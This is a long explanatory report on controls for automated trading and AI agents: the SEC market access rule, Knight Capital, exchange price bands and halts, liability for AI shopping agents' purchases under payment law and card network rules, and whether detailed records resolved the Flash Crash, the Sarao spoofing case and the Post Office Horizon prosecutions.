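The rule was mainly a response to "naked" access, in which a broker let a customer send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, without any checks. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not learn of them until afterwards. The rule covers any broker with direct access to an exchange or similar trading venue, even if it trades only with its own money. Knight traded partly with its own money.

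Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, brokers must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for the firm, and automatically reject any order that would exceed either one. They must count orders toward these limits when they send them, rather than when they are filled, because a fast program can build up a dangerous number of unfilled orders in seconds. Brokers can count an order at less than its full value if it is unlikely to be filled, based on a reasonable model.

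A broker may also divide a customer's limit between markets. In the SEC's example, a customer with a $1 million limit and access to five markets could have $200,000 at each. The broker could not raise the limit at one market even if the customer had used none of the credit at the others. This leaves some of the customer's credit unused, but the check at each market does not have to wait for information from the other four.

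Separate checks for mistakes in the order itself reject any order that has an unreasonable price or size or looks like a duplicate. They should catch the error when a trader means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. A credit limit would miss this error because both orders are worth $4,000.

The broker must control the checks itself. The SEC reasoned that a customer who ran them would be "policing itself", while the broker would be the first to bear the loss. A broker can buy the software from another company if that company is independent of the customer. It can also hand some legal checks to a second broker that knows the customer better, but it remains responsible for those checks.

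Knight's compliance staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The staff mostly listed the controls and confirmed that each worked, and did not consider what would happen if the router failed. The firm had checks on orders entering the router, but no adequate checks on orders leaving it. According to the SEC, Knight could have compared the two, which would have shown almost at once that the router was buying far more than customers had asked for.

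### Price bands and trading halts

A broker's checks cover only that broker's orders, so exchanges have a second set of limits for the market as a whole. Before 2010 these limits differed between exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that briefly slowed trading in a share when its price moved too fast. Korsmo (2014) notes in *High-Frequency Trading* that this mechanism went off at nearly 100 times its normal rate during the Flash Crash. But other venues could keep trading the same shares.

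Since 2013, every US exchange has applied the same price bands to each share, at a set percentage above and below its average price over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5% for most large companies during the main part of the day, and usually 10% for smaller ones. No exchange may execute a trade outside the bands. If the best available price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes so that buyers and sellers can reconsider.

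Market-wide halts stop trading in all shares. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, stops again if the fall reaches 13%, and ends for the day if it reaches 20%. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the session. The Flash Crash did not trigger the older version of these halts, which required a fall of 10%.

### One order through the checks

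Suppose a fund wants to buy 2,000 shares that are trading at $50. Because of a bug, its program orders 20,000 shares and offers to pay up to $58 each. The fund has a credit limit of $1 million and already has unfilled orders worth $300,000. The limits below are invented, except for the 5% band.

| Check | Limit | The faulty order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker: permission | Shares the fund may trade | An approved share | Passes |
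| Broker: credit | $1,000,000 | $300,000 + $1,160,000 | Blocked |
| Broker: size | 10,000 shares | 20,000 shares | Blocked |
| Broker: price | $55, or 10% above the market | $58 | Blocked |
| Exchange: price band | $52.50, or 5% above the recent average | $58 | No trade above $52.50 |

The order failed three checks, any one of which would have stopped it at the broker. If the bug had affected only the price, the order would have been for 2,000 shares at up to $58. It would have passed the credit and size checks, and only the price check would have blocked it. With a looser price limit of $60, the order would have reached the exchange, where the band would have limited the fund's overpayment to $2.50 a share, or $5,000 in all.

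A different bug could pass every check in the table. Suppose the program repeatedly buys 100 shares at $50.10 and sells them at $50, losing $10 each time. Each order is small and sensibly priced, and the fund never holds more than 100 shares. At 100 rounds a second, it would lose $3.6 million in an hour. To stop it, the broker would need a limit on repeated orders or on total losses. The rule requires checks for duplicates and for errors over a short period, but brokers must decide what counts as too many, and a strict limit would also block some legitimate traders.

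### Whether the limits work

The best test of market-wide halts came in March 2020, when pandemic fears triggered them on four days. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm, and recommended keeping the same thresholds. The exchanges were judging their own rules, though, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without the halts.

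Halts can also make a fall worse, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it starts. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) showed in a mathematical model that prices become more volatile as a halt approaches, which makes the halt more likely. China seems to have seen this effect in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the system. China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, while the first two American ones are six apart, so the Chinese failure is better evidence against setting thresholds close together than against halts in general.

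The evidence on pauses in single shares is mixed. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) used Nasdaq order data to study the pauses introduced after the Flash Crash. The pauses helped traders find a new price, but after trading resumed, prices were more volatile and the gap between offers to buy and sell was wider. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, including repeated pauses in some funds as their prices recovered. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

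The bands can fail too. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that publishes them led to trading pauses in about 40 stocks. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares, then worth over $600,000 each, briefly traded at $185.10, and the New York Stock Exchange had to cancel the trades.

Brokers' own checks are harder to study because an order they block never becomes public, so outsiders mostly hear about the errors that got through. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order to sell $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the other $189 billion through to a program that began selling it in pieces. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024. They found that the bank had no firm block on an order of that size, and that traders could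 dismiss pop-up warnings without reading them all.

Citigroup's controls stopped more than half of the mistaken order, but the bank still sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. A very large error can pass under a limit set far above what a trader could plausibly want to trade.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, published the most recent broad check on firms' controls, *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). It examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many applied them on internal servers, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around the controls. Some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, some compliance staff did not understand how they worked, and some firms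 tested their trading programs against too few market conditions.

CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, cites the review as evidence of "persistent weaknesses" across the industry. That is harsher than the review, which found that standards had improved since 2018. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked only two firms for formal assurances of improvement. But the review began with the firms' self-assessments, and Knight's own had been favourable. The FCA did not report how many errors the controls had stopped.

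### Limits for AI agents

Phil Venables was the chief information security officer of Goldman Sachs for 17 years and later held the same job at Google Cloud. In *The Former Google Cloud CISO's Take on AI*, a podcast from the security company Alice, he argues that AI agents need controls like the independent checks banks already use to detect and block misbehaviour by high-speed trading algorithms. An agent may respond differently to the same request, but a business needs its payments to follow the same rules every time. Venables would therefore put fixed checks around the agent instead of relying on the model to behave correctly.

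Venables would build many of these checks into the systems that agents use, such as a payment gateway, because a company may not have made the agent and cannot be sure how it will behave. Companies already protect such systems against mistakes by trained staff. The SEC reasoned similarly when it refused to let customers run the checks on their own orders. Venables now invests in security companies, which would profit from demand for such controls, but Knight's losses are independent evidence for his argument.

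Lloyd Blankfein, Goldman's former chief executive, worries about agents making mistakes at machine speed, and Fortune (2026) cites Knight as a precedent. The Bank of England is considering "kill switches" that could halt trading if AI models go wrong, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Someone must also know when to use such a switch. Knight's staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and they tried to repair theirs while it was still trading.

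The main objection is that trading limits depend on having something to count. A computer can total shares and dollars and check whether an order exceeds a limit. Many mistakes an agent might make can't be measured this way. It could delete the only copy of a file, send a confidential document to the wrong person or give a customer dangerous advice. A limit of 50 emails an hour would not prevent harm caused by the first email.

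Supporters can reply that the Market Access Rule requires brokers to block trades in forbidden securities and keep unauthorised people out of their trading systems, as well as set numerical limits. A company can similarly let an agent read files but not delete them. When an agent spends money, a numerical cap works much as it does in trading. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, argues that payment access is a good way to control agents because financial activity is easy to measure and detect, and providers can cut users off.

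For actions that fit neither a permission nor a cap, INFORMS (2026) recommends deciding in advance which ones need a person's approval, based on how serious and how reversible they are. For example, an agent that books travel could have an $800 cap and need approval for any nonrefundable ticket.

These measures cover only part of what agents do. An agent that answers customers' questions needs permission to write to them, and that permission can't allow helpful replies while blocking harmful ones. A person could approve each reply, but that would remove much of the reason for using an agent. Approval also protects the company only if the person reads the replies, and someone who approves hundreds a day may soon overlook problems, as Knight's staff did with the 97 emails.

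## AI shopping agents and the case for relying on existing law and private rules

People who oppose new mandates expect private rules to close the accountability gap in AI agents' purchases. A company that sells a shopping agent can cap its spending without waiting for a regulator, and a card network can refuse payments from agents that have no cap. They argue that the law already assigns responsibility, since courts have long experience of deciding when one party's purchase binds another. They also expect the firms that pay for mistakes to keep the records they need to avoid paying again, and these firms can change their rules faster than Congress can change the law.

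The history of payments best supports this view. Card networks settle millions of disputes a year under rules they wrote. American businesses and their banks divide the risk of wire fraud largely by agreement, under a 1989 model law.

### Agency law and software

Agency law consists mostly of rules that courts developed for people who act on behalf of others. Suppose a shop owner sends her buyer to a supplier and tells him to spend no more than $5,000. She must pay for anything he buys within that limit, because he has actual authority. If he spends $8,000, she may still have to pay. He has apparent authority if her own conduct, such as always paying his larger bills, gave the supplier good reason to think he could spend that much. If she has to pay, she can claim her loss from the buyer because he disobeyed her, and neither her claim nor the supplier's depends on why he overspent.

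Software doesn't fit these rules exactly. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) grew out of a symposium that the retail banking trade group held in autumn 2025 with card networks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates. Participants disagreed about whether agency law covers AI agents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard American summary of the subject, assumes that an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and one of its comments describes computer programs as their users' tools. On that view, an AI agent's purchase is the user's own. The user can't bring a claim of disloyalty against the software but may have a claim against the company behind it, since a company can be an agent and can promise to follow the user's instructions.

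Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also warned in September 2026 that the people who operate AI agents are accountable for them (Bolt, 2026, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*). Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, says a company's liability under consumer protection law therefore extends to what its agents do. Two years earlier, Ferguson had opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought the agency was stretching its powers by penalising a developer for what other people might do with a general tool.

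The two positions are consistent, but neither fully covers a shopping agent. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects the blame to fall on whoever wrote an agent's instructions, gave it its powers and held the records of what it did. With a shopping agent, these roles are split between the customer, who grants its powers, and the provider, who designs the software and usually keeps its logs.

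### How card networks settle disputes

When a customer disputes a card purchase, her bank can send the claim through the card network to the merchant's bank, which takes the money back from the merchant. This reversal is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence such as a delivery receipt, and if the two banks still disagree, the network decides. Network rules set out which evidence counts for each type of claim, so merchants know which records to keep.

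Mastercard's predecessor wrote its first rules in 1966, and the card networks have since extended their rules to debit cards and mobile phones. The networks promise that cardholders will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, although federal law would let banks charge at least $50 in many cases. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the networks decided they needed this promise to overcome customers' fear of using cards.

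The card networks got their best result by moving a loss between firms. American card issuers used to pay for most purchases that criminals made in shops with counterfeit cards. From October 2015, the major networks generally put that cost on the issuer's or the merchant's side, whichever had not adopted chip cards. A chip produces a new code for each transaction, which is much better evidence than a magnetic stripe that the real card was present. By the end of 2018, Visa reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by about three-quarters at merchants that had upgraded. Congress had not required the change. Some of the fraud moved to online purchases, where the chip didn't help, but the change still shows that a private rule can produce better records when it puts the loss on a firm that can reduce it.

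Bankers at the symposium feared that agents could generate more disputes than the system can handle. NewtonX's *A $385B liability vacuum* reports that Visa processed over 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019. But Visa's transactions rose by more than 80% over roughly the same period, so a smaller share of purchases was disputed. The networks have coped with growth so far, but they have not had to deal with a software fault that sends thousands of customers the wrong goods on the same day.

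Chargebacks rest partly on law. In 1974, Congress gave credit card customers a legal right to dispute billing errors, and the card networks built on that law and on the 1978 Act for debit cards. Their history is therefore better evidence of what private rules can add to a legal minimum than of how those rules would work without one.

### Wire transfers and the agreed security procedure

Businesses moved enormous sums by wire for decades before any comprehensive statute covered the risks. In 1989, the private legal bodies that draft the Uniform Commercial Code, a model business law for the states, added Article 4A to address those risks. Every state has adopted it in substantially the same form.

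Under Article 4A, a bank and its business customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a code, a telephone call or approval by a second employee. If a thief then sends a payment order, the customer usually bears the loss if the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The customer can shift the loss back to the bank by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own staff or systems. A court decides whether a procedure was reasonable, so a bank can't protect itself by writing a weak one into the contract.

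Courts applying the rule have decided both for and against banks. Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that handled property sales, turned down BancorpSouth's offer of a system that required two employees to approve each wire. In 2010 thieves used one employee's details to take $440,000, and a federal appeals court sided with the bank in 2014. In *Patco Construction v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves had sent more than $588,000 from a Maine builder's account over about a week. The bank's software had flagged the transfers as high risk, but nobody acted on the warnings. The court held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable.

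This approach could suit companies that use agents to buy supplies. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said at a banking conference in Miami in September 2026 that business purchases often recur and already follow rules about approved suppliers and budgets, which gives agents natural limits. Daly (2026), in *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, reports that Waller also wanted strong controls because these payments are typically larger than consumers'.

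Consumers are in a weaker position than companies. A company can ask its bank for a second approval or move its account, but a person who installs a shopping app accepts the provider's terms, usually without reading them. Article 4A is also legislation, although private bodies drafted it. Banks and businesses can settle the details by contract because a statute determines which contracts courts will enforce.

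### A $300 instruction and a $900 purchase

Suppose a customer gives a shopping agent access to her account and types, "Buy three office chairs, up to $300." She means $300 in total, but the agent buys three chairs at $300 each and pays $900.

If the agent paid from her bank account or with a debit card, her bank will probably treat the whole $900 as authorised. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a customer who gives her card to a relative or co-worker is fully liable for what that person spends, even beyond a limit she set, until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the account. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, published in June 2026, applies the same rule to AI agents and calls the position between a customer and her bank "largely settled". The bank must still prove that the payment was authorised, but it can do so by showing that she gave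 the agent access.

The Consumer Bankers Association is less certain and calls the rule's application to AI agents "unclear, at best". The rule refers to a person who received the means of access, and an agent is not a person, although the company that runs it is. Some new systems also give the agent a restricted substitute for the card number. If a court decided that these differences made the purchase unauthorised, a customer who complained promptly would lose at most $50, which is $850 less than if the purchase were authorised.

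Credit card law treats a purchase as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), an Alabama court decided a close equivalent with a human buyer. Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500, but received a bill for about $5,300. He had also asked American Express in writing not to let his account go above $1,000. The court held him liable, because otherwise a dishonest cardholder could lend out his card and then deny the charges. On that reasoning, the $900 purchase is authorised too.

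But credit cards offer a second route. Under Regulation Z, the federal rule for consumer credit, a customer can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. If she refuses the chairs, she can notify the card issuer in writing and withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. With a debit card, the money has already left her account, and any similar right comes mainly from the card network's rules.

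| How the agent paid | Does the $900 count as authorised? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or bank account | Probably, because she gave the agent access | Return the chairs, use any chargeback right in the network's rules, or claim against the provider |
| Credit card | Probably, because the agent had apparent authority | Refuse the chairs and dispute the charge, or claim against the provider |
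| Business account under Article 4A | Yes, if the bank followed the agreed procedure | Return the chairs or claim against the provider |

The answer in the last row would change if the business had also instructed its bank in writing not to accept orders above $300 from the agent, because Article 4A generally requires the bank to follow such an instruction. A limit given only to the agent does not protect the customer against the bank.

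In every row, she might recover the extra cost from the agent's provider. Goodwin thinks the real legal risk lies in such claims, because no statute resolves them and courts will have to decide case by case. But few customers are likely to sue over $600. Many online services require arbitration and rule out class actions, and participants in the bankers' symposium doubted that many people would pursue small claims.

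This weakens the argument that firms will create the evidence because they bear the losses. The customer bears the loss first on a debit card purchase, while a successful credit card dispute shifts it to the merchant, who may only have delivered the chairs the agent ordered. The provider could have prevented the mistake but may pay nothing. Goodwin expects large merchants to pass the risk to providers by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

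### How the payment protocols record permission

Technology and payment companies are trying to build the customer's limit into the payment itself. Waller said the question shifts from whether the buyer may pay to whether "an agent has the authority to pay on the buyer's behalf".

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025. It relies on digital signatures, which are codes that show who approved a document and no longer match if anyone alters it. In the version published that month, the purchase of the chairs would work as follows:

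1. The agent turns the customer's request into an "intent mandate". This lists what she wants, her price limit and when her permission expires, and includes the agent's restatement of the request in plain language. She signs it on her own device.
2. The agent finds the chairs, and the merchant signs a list of the exact items and the total price.
3. If the customer is present, she checks this list and signs it too, which makes it a "cart mandate". If she has left the agent to shop alone, it may complete the purchase only if the list meets the conditions in the intent mandate.
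4. A separate "payment mandate" tells the card network and her bank that an agent took part and whether she was present.
5. If she later disputes the purchase, the parties can compare what she signed with what the agent bought.

Mastercard's system, Agent Pay, registers approved agents and gives each one a token, a substitute card number tied to both the agent and the customer. The customer's bank can then see which agent made a payment, and a thief who steals the token can't easily use it elsewhere. In March 2026 Mastercard added a specification called Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, which links the customer's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase in one signed record. Each firm can see only the parts of the record it needs.

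Visa also uses tokens, and it imposes obligations on the companies that provide agents. According to Goodwin, providers must register with the network, authenticate the customer's instruction, enforce limits that match what she delegated and keep detailed records of each transaction. The network may fine a provider that breaks these rules. Compliance does not protect the provider from a lawsuit by a customer whose agent exceeded her instructions.

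### What a signed instruction proves

If the customer's intent mandate caps the total at $300, a computer can reject the $900 purchase before any money moves. If nobody checks the limit, the record still shows that the agent broke its instructions. The record may also change who is liable, because a merchant who received the $300 limit with the order would find it hard to argue that the agent appeared to have authority to spend $900.

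But the agent could have restated her request as "three chairs, up to $300 each". If she signed that without noticing the word "each", the record is good evidence that she authorised the purchase, because the signature is genuine and the mandate matches the cart. The error is in the agent's restatement. Her original message would show this, but it may exist only in the provider's logs.

Conditions that nobody thought to mention cause similar trouble. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight within all the customer's limits but leaves her only an hour to clear customs and check her bags again. She could argue that any traveller would expect enough time to make the connection. A signed list of her conditions can't settle the dispute, because she never stated that one. The provider could make her approve the details of every purchase, but then the agent would save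 her less time.

The record also does not show whether the agent served the customer's interests. If the provider earned a commission on expensive chairs, the mandates would look the same. Agency law requires human agents to disclose such conflicts, but participants in the bankers' symposium were unsure whether that law applies to software.

Goodwin advises providers and merchants to build a "defensible authorization chain", with precise limits and proof of what the customer reviewed. These measures are sensible, but they are meant to win disputes. Anderson found that British banks bought security hardware for much the same reason. Customers would benefit more if they could get the records, including their original requests.

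### How far private rules had spread by late 2026

Visa had predicted that 2025 would be the last year in which consumers shopped and paid alone. In September 2026 Waller still described purchases by agents as at an early stage, according to webindia123's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). He distinguished agents that search for products while the buyer keeps control from agents that shop and pay by themselves, and thought the second kind would need stronger safeguards. He warned that fraud detection systems, which look for unusual human behaviour, may need adjusting for agents.

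Approved agents can already make purchases through Mastercard's system, and the brokerage Robinhood launched a credit card for agents in May, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. But GFTN's *Agentic Commerce*, the programme for a November 2026 meeting of officials and companies, counts at least half a dozen competing protocols for identity, authorisation and payment, and notes that the platforms that process agents' transactions have not converged on any of them. A merchant that accepts one system's signed limits may not be able to read another's. Waller thought standards that work across platforms could help smaller merchants compete.

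American Express has the most generous private rule. In April 2026, according to the website State of AI, it introduced protection for purchases that go wrong because of an agent's mistake, but only if the agent is registered. Evotek's *Who Is Liable When AI Goes Shopping?* reports that critics say the protection focuses on errors and is less clear about what happens if a criminal takes control of an agent. Even so, it could help the customer with the $900 chairs, and it gives American Express a reason to refuse to register error-prone agents. American Express could make this promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it runs its network and issues most of its own cards, so it didn't first have to persuade thousands of banks.

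Competition could also weaken customers' protection. Merchants' card fees help pay for chargebacks and refunds, so an agent looking for the lowest price might choose a cheaper way to pay. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that new payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, may lack the protections that cards offer, and that federal law may not cover all of them. Customers would save a little on each purchase but might discover that they had less protection only when something went wrong.

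### The comparison with 1978

The Consumer Bankers Association says that payments by AI agents are as new today as electronic payments were in 1978, when Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It credits the Act with giving customers the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. But it concludes that immediate changes to the law "may be unnecessary" and suggests that the industry consider writing network rules for agents.

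The comparison supports the opposite conclusion at least as well, because in 1978 customers got their protection from a statute, and Congress barred banks from removing it by contract. The association represents banks, which would generally not have to pay for agents' mistakes if Goodwin's reading of the law is right, though it does acknowledge that customers may be liable for costly errors. Its better argument for waiting is that agents had made few purchases when it wrote, whereas the National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers could study real complaints before making its recommendations.

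Clemens, in *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, argues that uncertainty will itself slow the technology down. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a research group that wants outdated regulation removed, he asks the CFPB to update Regulation E and make clear that customers who authorise an agent do not give up all their rights to dispute errors. He goes too far in suggesting that they now have none. If a merchant charges $900 for a $90 cart, the bank must still correct the error, and a payment is still unauthorised if a criminal made it after tricking the customer into installing a fake agent. But he is right that customers have no such protection in the typical case, where a legitimate agent makes an honest mistake.

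Opinion in the industry is divided. An article in Open Banker argues that the familiar principles of identity, intent and liability can carry over to agents. But JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services said it was not clear who must put things right when an agent buys something nobody asked for, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*. In Congress, Representative Bill Foster questioned in June 2026 whether the law was ready for agents' payments that go wrong (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026) makes the broader objection that firms choosing security for their own benefit may ignore the cost of fraud to everyone else.

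Clemens's request could lead regulators to adopt a fairly modest rule, borrowed from Article 4A, that treats a payment as unauthorised when it exceeds a limit the bank or card network had already received. If the customer's $300 limit had reached her bank, she would owe no more than the ordinary $50, but she would still bear the risk of an instruction that only the agent had seen. If banks instead had to refund every purchase that a customer said exceeded her instructions, they would face the false claims that worried the court in *Martin*, and would pay for the faults of software they did not choose.

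## Whether a full record shows what happened and who was responsible

Supporters of compulsory records argue that if everyone could see what a system had done, people would agree on what went wrong and who should be held responsible. The Knight Capital case supports this view, since investigators traced the firm's loss to one server that a technician had failed to update.

Detailed records settled much less in three other disputes. Economists had accurate data on the futures trading of 6 May 2010 but still disagree about what caused the Flash Crash. Britain's Post Office prosecuted people on the basis of detailed accounts that were wrong. British banks had logs of disputed card payments, but the logs could not show whether the customer had agreed to the payments.

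### One large sale on 6 May 2010

The futures market is a good test because it already had the single record that the stock market lacked. All E-Mini trading took place on one exchange in Chicago. The Consolidated Audit Trail leaves out futures, so it would not have added to this record.

The official report of September 2010 described one sale as central to the crash. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous about Europe's debts, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

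Such a program can sell faster when it should slow down. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, its sales target for the next is 1,800. If fast traders then double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the target rises to 3,600, even though no new investor wants to buy. The report found this kind of trading in a 14-second period just before prices hit bottom, when high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

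By 2:45:28 the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their morning level. The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, objected the day after the report came out. It pointed out that the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, and that the fund made less than 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall. The fund also sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group was defending its own market, but its figures are consistent with those in the report.

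The disagreement is about what to compare the sale with. Volume counts a contract each time it changes hands, so it can be high even when few people want to keep what they buy. The traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers held no more than 6,000 contracts combined at any time that day or in the three days before. By that measure, a sale of 75,000 was very large.

### What the trades showed about high-frequency traders

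The figure of 6,000 comes from *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. They had a record of every regular E-Mini trade during the hours they studied from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. From more than 15,000 accounts, they picked out those that bought and sold throughout the day but never held a large position relative to their trading volume. They classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the rest of this group as Market Makers.

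They then measured second by second how each group's holdings moved with prices, and compared the crash with the previous three days. The relationship changed during the crash for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders. As prices fell sharply shortly before the pause, the High Frequency Traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had recently bought.

Normal behaviour can still do harm in abnormal conditions. In a draft of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made its effects worse. The published version emphasises that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. It draws no conclusion about cause from the link between prices and holdings, because each can affect the other.

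The study also had a gap that turned out to matter. It covered completed trades and left out orders that nobody had filled.

### The charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Mini futures from his parents' home. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders while intending to cancel them. According to the CFTC (2015), his program displayed four to six very large sell orders at a time and kept moving them to stay at least three or four price steps from the best offer, where other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them.

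The CFTC alleged that Sarao ran this program for more than two hours just before the crash, putting almost $200 million of selling pressure on the market. It said he had contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, which is a weaker claim than saying he caused it.

At a hearing in London, Sarao denied the accusations and said his only fault was "being good at my job" (Roberts, *5 years on, the effort to prevent another 'flash crash' is lagging*, 2015). In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud and agreed to pay $12.9 million (Fortune, 2016). He had already spent four months in jail, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention rather than more time in jail because he had helped prosecutors find other cheats (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

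Sarao's plea established that he had spoofed the market, but not how much his orders had mattered on 6 May. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined this using data on trades and waiting orders, timed to the millisecond. They found a large excess of sell orders well away from the current price, which fitted the allegations. But on the days they studied, such imbalances had little or no relationship to later prices. They concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash, and that the data were consistent with the official account that it resulted from one badly handled sale in a nervous market.

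The researchers couldn't rule him out completely. Some trading programs might have withdrawn from the market in response to his orders, and the researchers had no access to those programs' instructions.

### Why more data did not produce one cause

Aldrich and colleagues also found a new possible cause of the crash in the finer data. Public reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 began to arrive late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and prices started to recover. The timestamps are consistent with traders withdrawing because they were seeing old prices, but also with the rush of trading overwhelming the reporting system and delaying the reports.

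Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* offers another possible explanation. Traders normally keep futures and share prices in line by buying in the cheaper market and selling in the more expensive one. The paper presents evidence that this link may have broken down, which would have left the mutual fund dependent on buyers in the futures market alone.

Saying that the sale caused the crash means that the crash would not have happened without it, but nobody has a record of 6 May without the sale. Researchers can compare other days or build a simulation, as Aldrich and colleagues did, but the answer depends on their assumptions about how traders would have behaved. The crash may also have required several causes together. The sale might have done little harm on a calm day, and even with nervous traders, the market might not have crashed if the fund had sold more slowly.

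Most of the sequence of events is no longer in serious dispute. The market was unsettled, the fund sold on a huge scale, offers to buy ran out and prices recovered after the pause. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart*, his statement on the official report, that there was "no one culprit", and that still seems the best reading.

The records can still help hold people responsible. Prosecutors could convict Sarao of spoofing without proving that he crashed the market. But they first had to find him, which took almost five years. One reason, according to the HuffPost opinion article *Lessons from the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco*, was that the outside researchers who studied the crash could not see the data identifying who placed each order.

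### How Horizon's errors became convictions

The Post Office had a more basic problem, because some of its records were false. From 1999 it equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system from the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon used a branch's transactions to calculate how much cash the branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted how much it actually had. If there was a shortfall, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to make it up.

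A software fault could show a shortfall in a branch's accounts when no money had left the branch. In 2015 a subpostmistress was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash when her screen froze. She kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed that she had received £32,000, so she appeared to be £24,000 short. She could see what had gone wrong, but other faults were invisible from the branch.

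Subpostmasters had to declare that their accounts balanced before they could carry on trading, even if they could not explain or repay a shortfall. Declaring cash they did not have was false accounting, but if they reported the money missing, the Post Office could accuse them of theft. The Post Office investigated these cases itself and brought most of the prosecutions. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon.

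Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010, convicted of stealing £74,000. When the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, it said nobody had proved an actual loss, as opposed to a shortage that Horizon had generated. Her jury had in effect treated the difference between two figures as proof of theft, although one came from the system whose reliability she was questioning.

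### The presumption that computers work properly

Under a 1984 statute, English prosecutors who relied on a computer's record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this rule in 1997. It thought the rule was impractical for complex systems and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in data entry. Parliament repealed the rule with effect from 2000, while the Post Office was still installing its Horizon accounting system.

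Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly. The prosecution still had to prove guilt, but it did not have to show that the system had been working properly unless the defendant produced some evidence of a fault. The companies that ran the system held that evidence. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors that subpostmasters could not see.

Fujitsu also kept a much more detailed record of each branch's transactions than the one prosecutors usually showed to courts. The Post Office could request extracts, but its contract limited how many it could have each year without paying extra. In many prosecutions it did not obtain them, and courts convicted people without the fuller record.

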